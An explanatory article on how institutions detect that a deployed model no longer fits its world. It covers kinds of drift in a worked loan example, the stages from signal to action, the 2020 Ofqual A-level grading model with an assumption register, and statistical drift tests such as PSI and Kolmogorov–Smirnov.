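# How institutions notice that a deployed model's world has changed

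## What it means for a deployed model's world to change

A deployed model is a statistical model, rule-based system or AI model whose outputs people use in real decisions or services. A bank may use one to score loan applications, and a hospital may use one to identify patients who are getting worse. Such a model depends on assumptions about the people it covers, the data that describe them, the rules in force and how people use its output. Any of these assumptions can become false while the model is still in use. Drift is a change after deployment that makes a model's operating conditions differ from those its builders made or tested it for.

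Drift can occur without a technical fault. The review *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026) explains that a machine-learning system can stay online and return valid-looking responses while its predictions get worse. No error message appears because no code has failed. For example, a loan model that receives an income and a postcode will return a risk score even if income is no longer related to repayment.

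It is hard to say how often this happens. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) classed 53% of 36 documented AI failures as silent, meaning that only an audit, a complaint or a manual review exposed them, weeks or months later. The sample is small, and failures that end up in court records and regulatory filings are not typical, so the figure is not a reliable estimate of the share of all AI failures that are silent.

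Judging whether a model's answer is wrong requires ground truth, which is the correct answer for the case, established independently of the model. For a loan, it is whether the borrower repaid. The checks on Horizon, an accounting system the UK Post Office ran from 1999, lacked this independence because, as Bajaj points out, they treated the system's own output as ground truth. Horizon's false discrepancies led to the wrongful prosecution of more than 700 sub-postmasters. Ground truth also tends to come late. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples. A lender learns of a default only months after the decision, and a shop may learn of a fraud only when the bank reverses the charge.

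### Drift in a small loan model

A hypothetical lender has 1,000 borrowers a month and a model that considers only whether each borrower's income is steady or irregular. In the lender's past records, 800 borrowers had a steady income and 5% of them defaulted, while 200 had an irregular income and 20% of them defaulted. The model returns those two percentages as its scores. For simplicity, the lender accepts everyone and uses the scores only to decide how much money to set aside for losses. The model correctly predicts 80 defaults a month.

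X stands for the facts about a case and Y for its correct answer. P(X) is the mix of cases, P(Y) is how common each correct answer is, and P(Y|X) is the chance that an answer is correct given the facts.

Input drift is a change in P(X). Suppose delivery work booms and the lender now has 500 steady and 500 irregular earners, and each group defaults at the same rate as before. The model predicts 125 defaults and 125 happen. The lender loses more money, but every score is still right. Input drift does harm when it brings in more of the cases that the model already predicted poorly. If the true default rate for irregular earners had been 30% all along, the error would have affected a fifth of borrowers before the boom and half after it.

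A change in P(Y) is called label shift. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) sets out its strict form, in which outcomes change in frequency but the mix of cases behind each outcome, P(X|Y), stays the same. Suppose a recession doubles defaults to 160. Half the defaulters are still steady earners, and the 840 borrowers who repay are split between steady and irregular earners in the same proportions as before. The month's borrowers then include about 774 steady and 226 irregular earners, a small change in the mix. But the default rate rises to about 10% among steady earners (80 of 774) and 35% among irregular earners (80 of 226). The model still returns 5% and 20%, so it predicts about 84 defaults instead of 160.

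Concept drift is a change in P(Y|X). Suppose mortgage costs jump, and only steady earners have mortgages. There are still 800 steady earners and 200 irregular earners. Irregular earners default at 20% as before, but steady earners now default at 15%. The model predicts 80 defaults, and 160 happen. No statistic computed on the inputs can reveal this, because the inputs haven't changed.

| | Steady / irregular borrowers | True default rates | Defaults predicted | Defaults that happen |
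| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At launch | 800 / 200 | 5% / 20% | 80 | 80 |
| Input drift | 500 / 500 | 5% / 20% | 125 | 125 |
| Label shift | 774 / 226 | 10% / 35% | 84 | 160 |
| Concept drift | 800 / 200 | 15% / 20% | 80 | 160 |

The recession also changed P(Y|X), so it was concept drift too. Under Bayes' rule, P(Y|X) = P(X|Y)P(Y)/P(X), this is more or less unavoidable, because if P(Y) changes while P(X|Y) stays fixed, the other terms have to change too. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025) likewise says that label drift rarely occurs in isolation.

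Real cases are mixed in the same way. *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) gives rising wages as an example of input drift and a sudden change in the economy or in loan policy as an example of concept drift. But if prices rise along with wages, the same income buys less, so P(Y|X) changes too. *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* gives a clearer example of concept drift, in which a model of COVID-19 deaths trained on patients from before vaccination would badly overestimate the risk of death once the vaccine was widespread.

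### Changes that input statistics miss

Drift statistics compare a model's current inputs with earlier ones. Much of what can go wrong doesn't show up in those inputs, or shows up without any indication of its cause.

A new law or programme is the plainest example. If a government gives struggling borrowers a payment holiday, default rates change but the entries on the loan form don't. A rule can also change how people record the outcome. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021), a medical journal letter on causes of drift in hospitals, mentions that documented sepsis diagnoses rose measurably because hospitals were paid differently for sepsis than for other causes of death. A model trained on the older records would then look worse when tested on the newer ones, whether or not patients had changed.

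Putting a model to a new use also leaves its inputs unchanged. If the lender starts to use the score to set interest rates, an error that used to cost the lender some reserves will cost the borrower money, and nobody has tested the model for that purpose. The developer, which trains and supplies the model, is best placed to object but may not know about the new use. It is often a separate organisation from the deployer, which builds the model into a service or decision process. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards institute NIST, cites research finding that developers of general-purpose models do not know how people use them unless a deployer finds out and tells them.

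In *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records*, Nestor, McDermott and colleagues (2019) measured how models performed after data fields were redefined. The Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center had replaced its intensive-care record system in 2008, changing the code for heart rate from 211 to 220045. The researchers trained models on the hospital's earlier records and tested them on later ones. The worst affected was a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) predicting death in intensive care, whose AUROC fell by 0.29. AUROC is the probability that a model ranks a patient who died as higher risk than one who survived, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. When the researchers grouped 181 raw codes into 68 clinical concepts, so that both heart-rate codes fed one column, the drop shrank to 0.06. The experiment used old records and affected no patient's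 care. An input statistic would have caught this change, because the old columns went empty. An update that keeps a field's name but changes what counts as an entry would be much harder to detect this way, and Finlayson and colleagues warn that even routine updates can do this.

People also adapt to a model once they know how it works. In the 1990s Colombia began to score families from 0 (poorest) to 100 on their answers in an interview, and urban families scoring 47 or below could get subsidised health insurance. *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (Camacho and Conover, 2010) found that after municipal officials learned the formula, some time after July 1997, a sharp break appeared in the distribution of scores at exactly 47. Household surveys in which nobody had anything to gain showed no such break. The recorded scores mostly matched the recorded answers, so the formula was working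 correctly on answers that were often false. Applicants could have lied, but the break was larger where mayoral elections were more competitive, which suggests that local politicians were involved. Someone who checks the scores around the cutoff and has honest data for comparison can detect this manipulation.

Finally, a model can change the outcomes it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo et al., 2020) named this effect. For the lender that now sets interest by the score, each point of predicted risk might add enough interest to raise the actual default rate by a fifth of a percentage point. Irregular earners scored at 20% would then default at 24%. When the lender retrains on the new records, their score rises to 24%, interest rises again, and 24.8% default. With repeated retraining, the score and the default rate both settle at 25%. The model then looks accurate because its predictions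 match outcomes, although a fifth of those defaults come from interest set by its scores.

*Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a survey by Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), describes in general terms how deploying a model changes the data it faces. Let D(θ) be the data that follow from deploying a model with parameters θ. The model is performatively stable if no other model would do better on D(θ). It is performatively optimal if no other model would do better on the data that followed from its own deployment than this model does on D(θ). Repeated retraining leads to a stable model under fairly strong mathematical conditions, but a stable model need not be optimal. Acting on a prediction can also make it wrong. Some US school districts use predictions of which pupils will not graduate to decide whom to help, and when the help works, the prediction counts as an error.

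### Wrong from launch, gone wrong, or moved

A mismatch between a model and the world does not by itself show how it arose, though people tend to call every such mismatch drift. Sometimes the world has not changed, and the model relied on a false assumption from the start. Examples are Michigan's MiDAS, which accused unemployment claimants of fraud, and England's 2020 formula for A-level grades, which was in use for only part of one August and had no time to go out of date. Other models were sound at launch and became wrong later, as the intensive-care models did when the record system changed. A model can also be sound where its builders developed it but wrong where someone later uses it. *Considering the missing science of retraining and maintenance in medical artificial intelligence* separates temporal drift, which comes with time, from setting drift, which comes from using a model somewhere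 unlike the place its training data came from. Having passed a test in the old setting is little help in the new one. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* calls a single outside test of a medical model "only a snapshot" of one location, period and patient group.

The borders blur. An urban hospital that buys rural clinics has changed its patients and moved its model in one transaction.

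Whether a model became wrong or was always wrong makes little difference to most ways of noticing the problem. A comparison with ground truth exposes both kinds of error. So does a complaint, since a person wrongly refused a benefit has the same grievance whether or not the rule was once right. Drift statistics are an exception. They use an earlier period as the standard, so they won't reveal errors the model was already making then.

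The remedies differ. A model that was wrong from launch has no sound earlier version to restore, so the organisation has to withdraw or rebuild it and reopen decisions going back to the first day. If the model became wrong later, the organisation needs to know when the change happened, because decisions made before then may stand. It may need to retrain the model on newer data or, if a data field broke, only repair the data pipeline. A model moved to a new setting can keep working in the old one. Finlayson and colleagues suggest first running it in the new setting with its output hidden from clinicians.

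### From signal to action

A deployed model's assumptions go unchecked unless someone builds a check, and even then a person has to respond to the result. Noticing change therefore depends on institutions. There must first be a signal, such as a shift in a statistic, a customer's complaint, or a nurse's distrust of an alert. Someone must interpret it as a sign that the model no longer fits, and that interpretation must reach a person with authority over the model, who must then act.

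Alerts are hard to interpret because the same alert can have several causes, each calling for a different response. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025), a review of 94 studies of monitoring, gives the example of an alert that visits from younger users to a website have dropped. If the cause is a marketing campaign aimed at older shoppers, the right response is to wait. If it is a rival's sale, the model needs retraining, and if it is a fault in the data feed, the feed needs repair.

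Mistaking a data fault for a real change in users can make estimates of a model's performance less accurate, as a 2026 paper by Leest and colleagues showed in simulation. They estimated the current F1-score, a measure from 0 to 1 that balances missed cases against false alarms, of a model that predicts which subscribers will leave a music service. A method that assumes a real change in the users was off by 0.01 on average when users had become less active. When a failed database join had instead set half the users' recorded activity to zero, the same method was off by 0.16, worse than assuming no change at all (0.09).

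An institution may interpret a change correctly and still fail to respond. According to the 2025 review, engineers often keep their monitoring rules only in chat threads or personal notes, so a colleague who gets an alert may not know what it was for. A participant in one of the NIST workshops that Rao and colleagues draw on found it unclear what the plan was once someone had detected an anomaly. If the deployer notices the problem but only the developer can retrain the model, the deployer also has to warn the developer. Those who receive a warning may still not act on it. NYU CIC's *Warning Without Response*, on the prevention of violent conflict, reports that early warnings often fail to bring timely action, partly because of limited political will.

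Detection lag is the time between a change in the world and its recognition by someone with authority over the model. The lag starts on launch day for a model that was wrong from launch, and on the first day in the new setting for a model that was moved. Any comparison of cases should also include time to action, measured from recognition, because an organisation can recognise a fault and leave the model running.

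| Stage | Begins when | Ends when |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Signal | the world changes | a person or system first records a trace of the mismatch |
| Interpretation | the trace exists | someone concludes that the model no longer fits |
| Reaching authority | someone has drawn that conclusion | a person with power over the model recognises it |
| Action | that person knows | the organisation corrects, restricts or stops the model |

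Public health already times its work in stages like these. The 7-1-7 target gives a health system seven days to detect an outbreak after it emerges, one day to notify the responsible authority and seven more to complete the early response. Detection means the first record in any system, which corresponds to the signal stage, and notification covers both interpretation and reaching authority. *Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response* (Bochner, Makumbi and colleagues, 2023) applied the target to 41 events in five countries, which officials chose rather than sampled at random. The median times for the three stages were 6, 0 and 8 days, but the slowest detection took 157 days and only 11 events met all three targets. A single total would have hidden where the obstacles arose at each stage. Most obstacles to detection arose in clinics and communities, often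 because health workers did not suspect the disease, while delays in notification and response arose most often at district or state level.

Small failure rates at each stage also add up. *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response* covers 1,435 events in Thailand, of which 85% met the target for detection, 73% for notification and 83% for response. Only 50% met all three, which is about the product of the three rates.

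Measuring how long a change went unnoticed requires a start date, which is harder to set for a slow change in who repays loans than for the introduction of a new record system. For diseases that are always present, Bochner and colleagues date emergence from the day when cases exceed their usual level by an amount fixed in advance. A lender could similarly decide at launch how far defaults may depart from the prediction before the world counts as changed. Otherwise someone has to choose the start date afterwards, when there may be reasons to prefer a late one.

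## Recording what the model assumes: the 2020 A-level grades

People can notice that an assumption has failed only if they know the model depends on it. An assumption register is a list of what must be true for a model to work, with an owner, an observable warning sign and a review date for each item. The model that set A-level grades in England in 2020 is a useful example of what such a list should cover. It was in use for only four days, too short a time to monitor its inputs or retrain it, so a check could have helped only before launch.

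English pupils usually take A-levels at 18, and universities admit applicants largely on the results. In March 2020 the government cancelled that summer's exams because of COVID-19. It told Ofqual, the exams regulator, to award grades another way while keeping their distribution close to that of earlier years. For each subject, schools and colleges sent in the grade they thought each pupil would most likely have achieved and a ranking of their pupils from strongest to weakest. Ofqual designed a statistical model to turn this information into final grades.

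### How the model produced a grade

Ofqual called it the Direct Centre Performance model, where "centre" means a school or college. Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) explains that the model first predicted how many of each grade a school should get in a subject. The teachers' ranking of their pupils then determined who got which grade. The grades that teachers had proposed counted only in small classes.

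The prediction started from c, the share of the school's pupils who got a certain grade or higher in the subject from 2017 to 2019. The model adjusted c if the 2020 pupils had done better or worse than earlier ones in their GCSEs, the exams taken at 16. To do this, Ofqual divided pupils nationally into ten bands by average GCSE result and calculated how often pupils in each band had reached each A-level grade. Applying those national rates to the school's earlier pupils gives p, the share who would have reached the grade at a typical school. Applying them to the 2020 pupils gives q.

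Some pupils had no GCSE results on file, so the model scaled the adjustment by r. This is the share of pupils with results on file, either this year or in the earlier years, whichever is lower. The predicted share at the grade or higher is then

P = c + r(q − p)

Ofqual's report also gives the formula as an equivalent weighted average, (1 − r)c + r(c + q − p).

Suppose 20% of a school's earlier pupils got an A or A* (the top grade) in a subject. At national rates, 24% of those pupils would have got these grades, and so would 30% of this year's class, which did better at GCSE. If 80% of pupils have results on file, P is 20% + 0.8 × (30% − 24%), or 24.8%. In a class of 25 that is 6.2 pupils, so the six pupils the teachers ranked highest get an A or A*.

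This school did a little worse than national rates imply, and the formula carries that shortfall forward, as it would a school's success. After the results came out, FFT Education Datalab, an education research group, argued that the GCSE adjustment ignored how far a school had raised its pupils above their earlier attainment, and so would lower grades at schools with a strong record. The argument has some force when a school's intake changes, because the model assumes that weaker GCSE results will lower A-level results by the national amount, even at a school that is good at helping weaker pupils catch up. It is wrong when the intake has not changed, because q then equals p and the prediction is the school's own record.

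The last step controlled the national distribution of grades. Exam boards gave each pupil a notional mark based on the pupil's position within the predicted grade, then set national grade boundaries on those marks. A pupil close to a boundary could move up or down a grade as a result.

Ofqual treated small classes differently because a few past results are a poor guide to the next ones. It measured size by the harmonic mean of the school's entries in the subject in 2020 and its total entries in that subject over the earlier years. Below 5, pupils got their teachers' grades. Above 15, the formula applied in full, and in between the model mixed the two. A class of 8 at a school with 24 earlier pupils has a harmonic mean of 12, so the teachers' grades would count for (15 − 12)/(15 − 5), or 30%, of the prediction.

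### Why Ofqual adjusted the teachers' grades

Ofqual expected teachers to grade generously, and they did. Their grades would have raised the share of A*s from 7.7% in 2019 to 13.9%, and the share at B or above from 51.1% to 65%. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed said they had generally predicted how a pupil would do on a good day. Some pupils have a bad day in any exam, so predictions that are each reasonable can add up to an implausible national result.

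Ofqual was also concerned about fairness between schools. It had no time to train teachers to a common standard, and a pupil with cautious teachers could lose a university place to an equally good pupil with generous ones. In one school that Ofqual later described, 48.5% of biology pupils had got an A or A* over the previous three years, and in 2020 the teachers proposed an A or A* for every pupil. Research suggested that teachers are better at ranking pupils than at predicting their grades, so Ofqual kept the teachers' ranking and took the number of each grade from the school's record.

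The concern about inflation proved correct once Ofqual dropped the model. Under the model, the share of grades at A or above rose by 2.4 percentage points from 2019. With teachers' grades it rose by 12.9 points, according to Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020), and the rise ranged from 9 points in maths to 22 in music. *An evaluation of centre assessment grades from summer 2020* (Stratton, Zanin and Noden, 2021) compared the teachers' grades with exam results from 2018 and 2019. The teachers' grades were about half a grade higher on average, but their relationship to pupils' backgrounds and types of school had hardly changed, so they added little new bias between groups.

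### What the 2019 test could measure

Ofqual compared eleven versions of the model. There were no 2020 exam results to test them on, so it used each version to predict the 2019 grades from earlier years' data and compared the predictions with the grades pupils had received. The version it chose was among the most accurate, and the exam boards could run it more easily than the alternatives.

In 51 of 55 A-level subjects, more than 90% of the model's predictions were within one grade of the real result, excluding schools with fewer than ten pupils in the subject. Accuracy generally fell as classes got smaller, and in A-level biology it was also lower at schools with weaker past results. "Within one grade" is also a loose standard for this purpose. It counts a B as accurate for a pupil who would have earned an A, though the lower grade can lose that pupil a university place.

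The test had a more serious weakness. Teachers had not ranked their pupils in 2019, so Ofqual ranked the pupils by their exam marks. George Constantinides, a professor of digital computation at Imperial College London, said in the Science Media Centre's *expert comments on the Ofqual interim report* that this made the model look more accurate than it was.

For example, suppose six pupils in a class of 25 would earn an A. If the model predicts six As and uses the true ranking, all six go to the right pupils. If the teachers swap the sixth and seventh pupils, two pupils get the wrong grade. The 2019 test could detect mistakes in the number of As, but it assumed the ranking was correct. Ofqual stated this condition in its report, which describes the model's accuracy as broadly comparable with that of a normal year "when assuming that the rank orders submitted by centres are correct".

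In the same set of comments, Tom Fincham Haines of the University of Bath went further and said that Ofqual had chosen the version that was best at cheating. This is harder to establish, because the rival versions also used rankings to assign grades, so the true rankings would have inflated their measured accuracy too. Even without teachers' rankings, a tester can estimate the effect of ranking errors by swapping some neighbouring pupils in the true ranking and measuring how quickly accuracy falls.

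### From early warnings to withdrawal

Before results day, much of the public concern was about exceptionally able pupils at schools with ordinary results. On 21 July Ofqual outlined its method at an online symposium. Five days later Sherwood (2020) discussed the slides in *Ofqual's Summer Symposium, Slide 12*, the ninth in a series of posts on that year's grades for the Higher Education Policy Institute, a think tank.

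Ofqual's own analysts were looking into the same concern. Ofqual's *Standardisation of grades in general qualifications in summer 2020*, published in December 2020, describes how they searched for pupils whom the model might misjudge. One screen picked out pupils whose GCSE results were more than two standard deviations above their class average, whom teachers had ranked first or second, and whose model grade differed from their teachers' grade. It flagged 2,485 entries, about 0.3% of the total (an entry is one pupil taking one subject). A second screen used the teachers' grades in place of GCSE results and flagged 2,272. Only 701 entries were on both lists.

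Looking at individual cases did not always show whether the model's grade was right. One pupil, first in a class of 12, had an A* from the teachers and a B from the model. The teachers had been only slightly generous to the class as a whole, so Ofqual judged the result anomalous. Another pupil, first in a class of 37, fell from an A* to a C, but the teachers' grades at that school were on average more than a grade above the model's. Ofqual thought some reduction was justified but could not tell how much.

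Ofqual left such grades to an appeals process after results day rather than correcting them automatically, because automatic correction would have changed some sound grades and missed some bad ones. That was a reasonable argument against automatic correction, but a weaker one against having a person review the flagged cases before results day. Appeals also came late for pupils who needed a university place, since many decisions that depended on the grades would be made on results day.

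Pupils got their results on 13 August. The model had lowered 39.1% of the teachers' grades, left 58.7% unchanged and raised 2.2%. About two-thirds of pupils had at least one grade lowered. FFT Education Datalab described one class of 27 where nobody had failed in the previous three years. The model still predicted that 2.3% of the class, or 0.62 of a pupil, would get a U, the failing grade, and one pupil got a U.

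The rule for small classes also helped some kinds of school more than others. The share of grades at A or above rose by 5.4 points at independent (fee-paying) schools and by 0.2 points at sixth-form colleges. About 8% of entries at independent schools were in small classes, compared with under 1% at sixth-form colleges. Ofqual found no evidence that the grades were systematically biased against disadvantaged pupils. The gap between the two kinds of school remained when teachers' grades replaced the model's, with rises of 17.1 points at independent schools and 9.7 points at sixth-form colleges.

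On 17 August Ofqual announced that every pupil would get the higher of the teachers' grade and the model's. The teachers' grade stood in 97.8% of cases. The appeals process never ran, as Ofqual's *Further evaluation of summer 2020 awarding* (2020) confirms.

Withdrawal came very quickly, four days after launch, but the main warnings had come before launch. Ofqual had partly understood them. It knew that some grades would be unreliable, but treated this as a small problem that appeals could fix.

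The Royal Statistical Society asked for an outside review (*RSS welcomes the publication of OSR's review*, 2021). The resulting report, the Office for Statistics Regulation's *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence* (2021), covered England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, which had used different models and had all had to reissue their grades. The review found that the teams had acted with integrity and that public confidence was always going to be very hard to win. It also found that the regulators had not published their full methods in advance, that few outside statisticians had been able to challenge those methods, and that people had checked few individual results before release. It called the concern over large gaps between teachers' grades and final grades predictable. One of its lessons was that ministers and officials who commission a model should make sure they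 understand its assumptions.

### Assumption-based planning and a register for the A-level model

Assumption-based planning is a method for this kind of problem. James Dewar and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, designed it for the US Army and published a guide to it in 1993. Planners first list the assumptions behind a plan and pick out the load-bearing ones, whose failure would force a major change of plan. They then ask which of these are vulnerable, meaning that some plausible event could make them false while the plan is still in use.

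For each vulnerable assumption, planners choose a signpost, an event or measurement that would indicate the assumption is failing. They can also take shaping actions, which make an assumption more likely to hold, and hedging actions, which prepare for its failure. Clearer guidance to teachers on ranking would have been a shaping action for the A-level model. The appeals process and the autumn exams that Ofqual arranged were hedging actions, though both would have come after most universities had filled their places.

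An assumption register applies the same idea to a model in use. The one below is a reconstruction made in hindsight. The evidence comes from Ofqual's documents, but the warning signs, owners and dates are illustrative.

| Assumption | Evidence at the time | Warning sign | Owner | Review date (2020) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A school's results stay close to its recent record | Schools' results had stayed fairly stable through a reform of the exams | Teachers' grades are far above the record and the school can document a reason | Ofqual's head of modelling | 15 June, when teachers' grades are in |
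| A change in intake shifts results by the same amount at every school | Exam boards use the national rates each year, for large groups | The 2019 test shows large errors at schools whose intake had changed | Exam boards' statisticians | 31 May, before Ofqual chooses a model |
| Teachers' rankings can stand in for exam marks | Research suggests teachers rank better than they grade; the 2019 test provides no evidence | Accuracy falls sharply when testers swap neighbouring pupils | Ofqual's head of research | 31 May, before schools submit rankings |
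| Accuracy on 2019 data carries over to 2020 | One test year, without the rule for small classes | The same test on 2018 gives much worse results | An outside statistician | 30 June |
| Small classes can keep teachers' grades without an unfair advantage | A simulation added 0.9 points at A or above overall, but over 5 points at A or A* in 14 subjects | Top grades rise much more in one type of school than in another | Ofqual's equality lead | After the first full run |
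| Appeals can correct the grades of unusual pupils | Two screens each flagged about 0.3% of entries, mostly different ones | Universities will not hold places open during appeals | Ofqual's head of appeals | 1 August |

Ofqual had already written most of this down, naming the first two assumptions in its outlier study and stating the condition about rankings in its interim report. But the interim report was 319 pages long and came out on results day, too late for a reader to change anything. A one-page table with dates in May and June would have given the minister and Ofqual's board something to question while they could still act.

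The register would probably have helped most in its row on rankings. Every grade outside the smallest classes depended on the teachers' ranking. The assumption behind it was vulnerable because a ranking can force teachers to choose between pupils who are almost equal, yet the accuracy test did not check it. This is easy to miss in a long report, where the accuracy figures and the condition attached to them can be many pages apart. A register puts them in the same row and requires the owner to explain why the evidence is so thin.

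A register can also become a formality. If the person who built the model owns the assumption, and nobody measures the warning sign, the assumption will stay marked as sound until the model fails. The review date matters too, because checks made after the grades had gone out could only have explained what went wrong.

### When nobody writes down the assumption that fails

One objection to recording assumptions is that people write down the ones they already doubt, and the model may fail because of one they never thought of.

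The A-level case gives the objection some support, because the model's grades were less likely than ordinary exam results to be two or more grades away from the teachers'. The gap was that large for 3.6% of the model's grades, compared with 8.8% of exam results in a 2005 study of five A-level subjects that Ofqual cites. The comparison is rough, because the study is old and the model left teachers' grades unchanged for many small classes.

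People accept such surprises from exams because the pupil sat the paper. Ofqual later concluded that pupils had rejected the model's grades because they had been given no chance to show what they could do. It had earlier compared the model's accuracy with the consistency of ordinary marking, as if errors of the same size would be equally acceptable from either source. The statisticians who made the comparison would probably not have listed equal acceptability as an assumption.

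Outside reviewers can catch some of what the builders miss. Constantinides identified the problem with the 2019 rankings within days of seeing the full report, and he could have done so in June. Ofqual had consulted experts from the exams world, but the Office for Statistics Regulation found limited agreement among professional statisticians on the method. Consulting more statisticians might not have helped with public acceptance, though, because they could easily have made the same comparison with marking error. To help with public acceptance, the reviewers needed to include pupils, parents and university admissions staff. The regulators did test their plans on the public, but according to the review they asked mostly about how grades would be calculated and less about how individuals would be affected.

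Publishing a method before using it allows people to review it whom nobody thought to invite. The regulators had several reasons for holding back the details, including short deadlines, a wish to spare pupils anxiety and a fear that schools would change the grades they submitted. That last risk was real, because a teacher who knew that very small classes would keep their submitted grades would have had a reason to be generous with them. But schools submitted their grades and rankings in June, and publishing the details after that could not have affected them. Ofqual was still settling parts of the method that month, so it could not have given critics the whole summer, but it could probably have given them a few weeks with the formula and the rule for small classes, as well as an outline on slides.

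Another way to find a hidden assumption is to work out, from the formula alone, which cases the model must get wrong. For example, a school may never have had an A* in a subject, and its class this year may be like its earlier ones except for one brilliant pupil. In the example table in Ofqual's report, 36% of pupils in the top GCSE band got an A*. The new pupil therefore raises the class's predicted number of A*s from zero to about 0.36, which rounds back to zero. The pupil cannot get an A* before the national boundaries move, whatever the teachers say and however well the pupil would have done in the exam. With two such pupils the total would be 0.72, which rounds to one, so the pupil ranked first would get an A*.

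A search like this lets a minister judge an abstract assumption about continuity by looking at one pupil's result. The minister may not know what to make of 90% accuracy within one grade, but can say whether they would defend that pupil's result in public. If they would not, the team has found an assumption about public acceptance that it can add to the register while there is still time to change the model. The search does not show how many pupils are affected, and Ofqual's screens suggest that the number is hard to estimate.

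## Monitoring a model's inputs for drift

When a model stays in use longer than the A-level model did, an organisation can check some of the model's assumptions automatically. The easiest to check is that new cases still resemble the ones its builders used. Each case comes with the data needed for this check, so a lender can compare this week's applicants with earlier ones long before it learns who has defaulted.

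### Choosing the reference and the time window

The comparison needs a reference sample and a current one. The reference can be the model's training data, data its builders held back for testing, or records from a later period when the model was performing well. Builders often clean training data differently from live data, which makes the two samples differ on the first day of deployment.

A fixed reference can reveal slow changes that a moving one hides. Suppose 20% of a lender's borrowers have irregular earnings when the model is launched, and that share grows by two percentage points a month. No month looks unusual next to the one before, but after a year the share is 44%. A moving reference is better for detecting sudden faults, because last week's data are usually closer to this week's than the launch data are. An organisation can run both comparisons.

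The current window might be a day, a week or a month. A shorter window reveals a fault sooner but contains fewer records, so chance affects the result more. Seasonal changes also show up as drift, so a shop that compares December with November will find drift every year.

It makes sense to check that the data are intact before applying any statistics. Simple rules can test whether a table arrived on time with about the usual number of rows, how many values are missing, and whether every customer's age is between 0 and 120. For *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (2025), Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues held seven focus groups with 37 practitioners at six organisations, and faults in the data were the main kind of failure in six of the seven groups. One team found that a filter in its own code had been discarding a quarter of its data for months, a fault that a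 daily row count would probably have exposed at once.

### Tests, distances and classifiers

A two-sample test measures how easily chance could explain the difference between two samples. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, for example, compares the share of each sample below each value and finds the largest gap. If 40% of earlier borrowers earned less than £25,000 and 52% of current ones do, the gap at that income is 12 percentage points. The p-value is the probability that the largest gap would be at least as wide as the one found if both samples came from the same population. A test at the 1% level raises an alarm when the p-value is below 1%.

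A distance measure gives the size of the difference instead. Banks mostly use the population stability index, or PSI. Analysts sort the records into groups, such as income bands, and for each group take its share of the reference sample, e, and its share now, a. Then

PSI = Σ (a − e) ln(a/e)

Suppose the shares of borrowers with low, middle and high incomes move from 50%, 30% and 20% to 35%, 30% and 35%. The low band contributes (0.35 − 0.50) × ln(0.35/0.50), or 0.054. The middle band contributes nothing, and the high band contributes 0.15 × ln(0.35/0.20), or 0.084. The PSI is the sum, about 0.14. The change in a band's share always has the same sign as the logarithm of the ratio of its new share to its old one, so no band can contribute a negative amount and changes in different bands cannot cancel out.

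By custom, a PSI below 0.1 requires no action, a value from 0.1 to 0.25 calls for investigation, and a value above 0.25 may mean the model needs rebuilding. The 0.14 in the example would therefore call for investigation. The lender with a growing share of irregular earners would get a PSI of at most 0.0024 by comparing each month with the one before, but 0.27 by comparing with launch.

These thresholds are conventions. Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues (2023), in *The Population Resemblance Statistic*, trace them to Edward Lewis's 1994 book on credit scoring and call them arbitrary. Yurdakul and Naranjo, in *Statistical properties of the population stability index*, point out that people use them without considering how often they produce false alarms or miss real changes. The numbers also vary; *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures for medical AI, puts the upper threshold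 at 0.2.

A manager may find a simpler measure more useful. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) suggests adding up the smaller of the two shares in each group. In the income example that is 35% + 30% + 20%, so the two distributions overlap by 85%.

Measures of one field at a time can miss a change in how fields combine. Suppose half of a lender's borrowers are under 30 and half have irregular incomes, with no connection between the two. If all the irregular earners are later under 30 but both shares are still half, both PSIs are zero. Analysts can detect such changes by training a classifier to tell old records from new ones. If its AUROC (here the probability that it ranks a new record above an old one) is near 0.5, the test has detected no difference. The classifier must be able to model interactions between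 fields, which a basic logistic regression cannot.

Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, compared several of these methods on a public dataset of people's incomes, gradually raising the recorded ages by up to 20 years. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test raised an alarm on up to 90% of the days with drift, and the classifier on at most 46%. But only the age field changed, which favours tests of single fields, and the classifier was a logistic regression.

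### Why so many alarms are false

A model may use hundreds of input fields, called features. If an organisation tests 200 features every day at the 1% level, it should expect two false alarms a day, or 730 a year, when nothing has changed. If the features are independent, 87% of days will have at least one false alarm.

PSI has a different problem with small samples. If nothing has changed, its average value is roughly the number of groups minus one, divided by the number of current records. With ten groups and 50 borrowers, that is 0.18, well above the first threshold. In simulations by Potgieter and colleagues, 24% of such samples reached 0.25 by chance, compared with under 1% of samples of 100. Singh used a threshold of 0.2 to monitor 14 features over 30 simulated days with no drift. With 50 records a day, PSI raised an alarm on all 30 days. With 200, it did so on an average of 1.6 days.

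Significance tests become too sensitive with very large samples. Du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of a bank whose customers were 50% men when it built its model and are now 50.5% men. With 100,000 customers, the p-value is 0.15%, so a test at the 1% level flags the change, although hardly anyone would think it mattered. With 1,000 customers, the p-value would be about 75%. The test is working correctly in both cases, because it is designed to detect any difference at all, and in a large enough sample there nearly always is one. The PSI for this change is only 0.0001.

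A common way to reduce false alarms is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. For 200 features, each test then uses a level of 0.005% instead of 1%, and the organisation can expect one false alarm about every 100 days. But a change in a feature's average then has to be about 1.6 times as large to raise an alarm.

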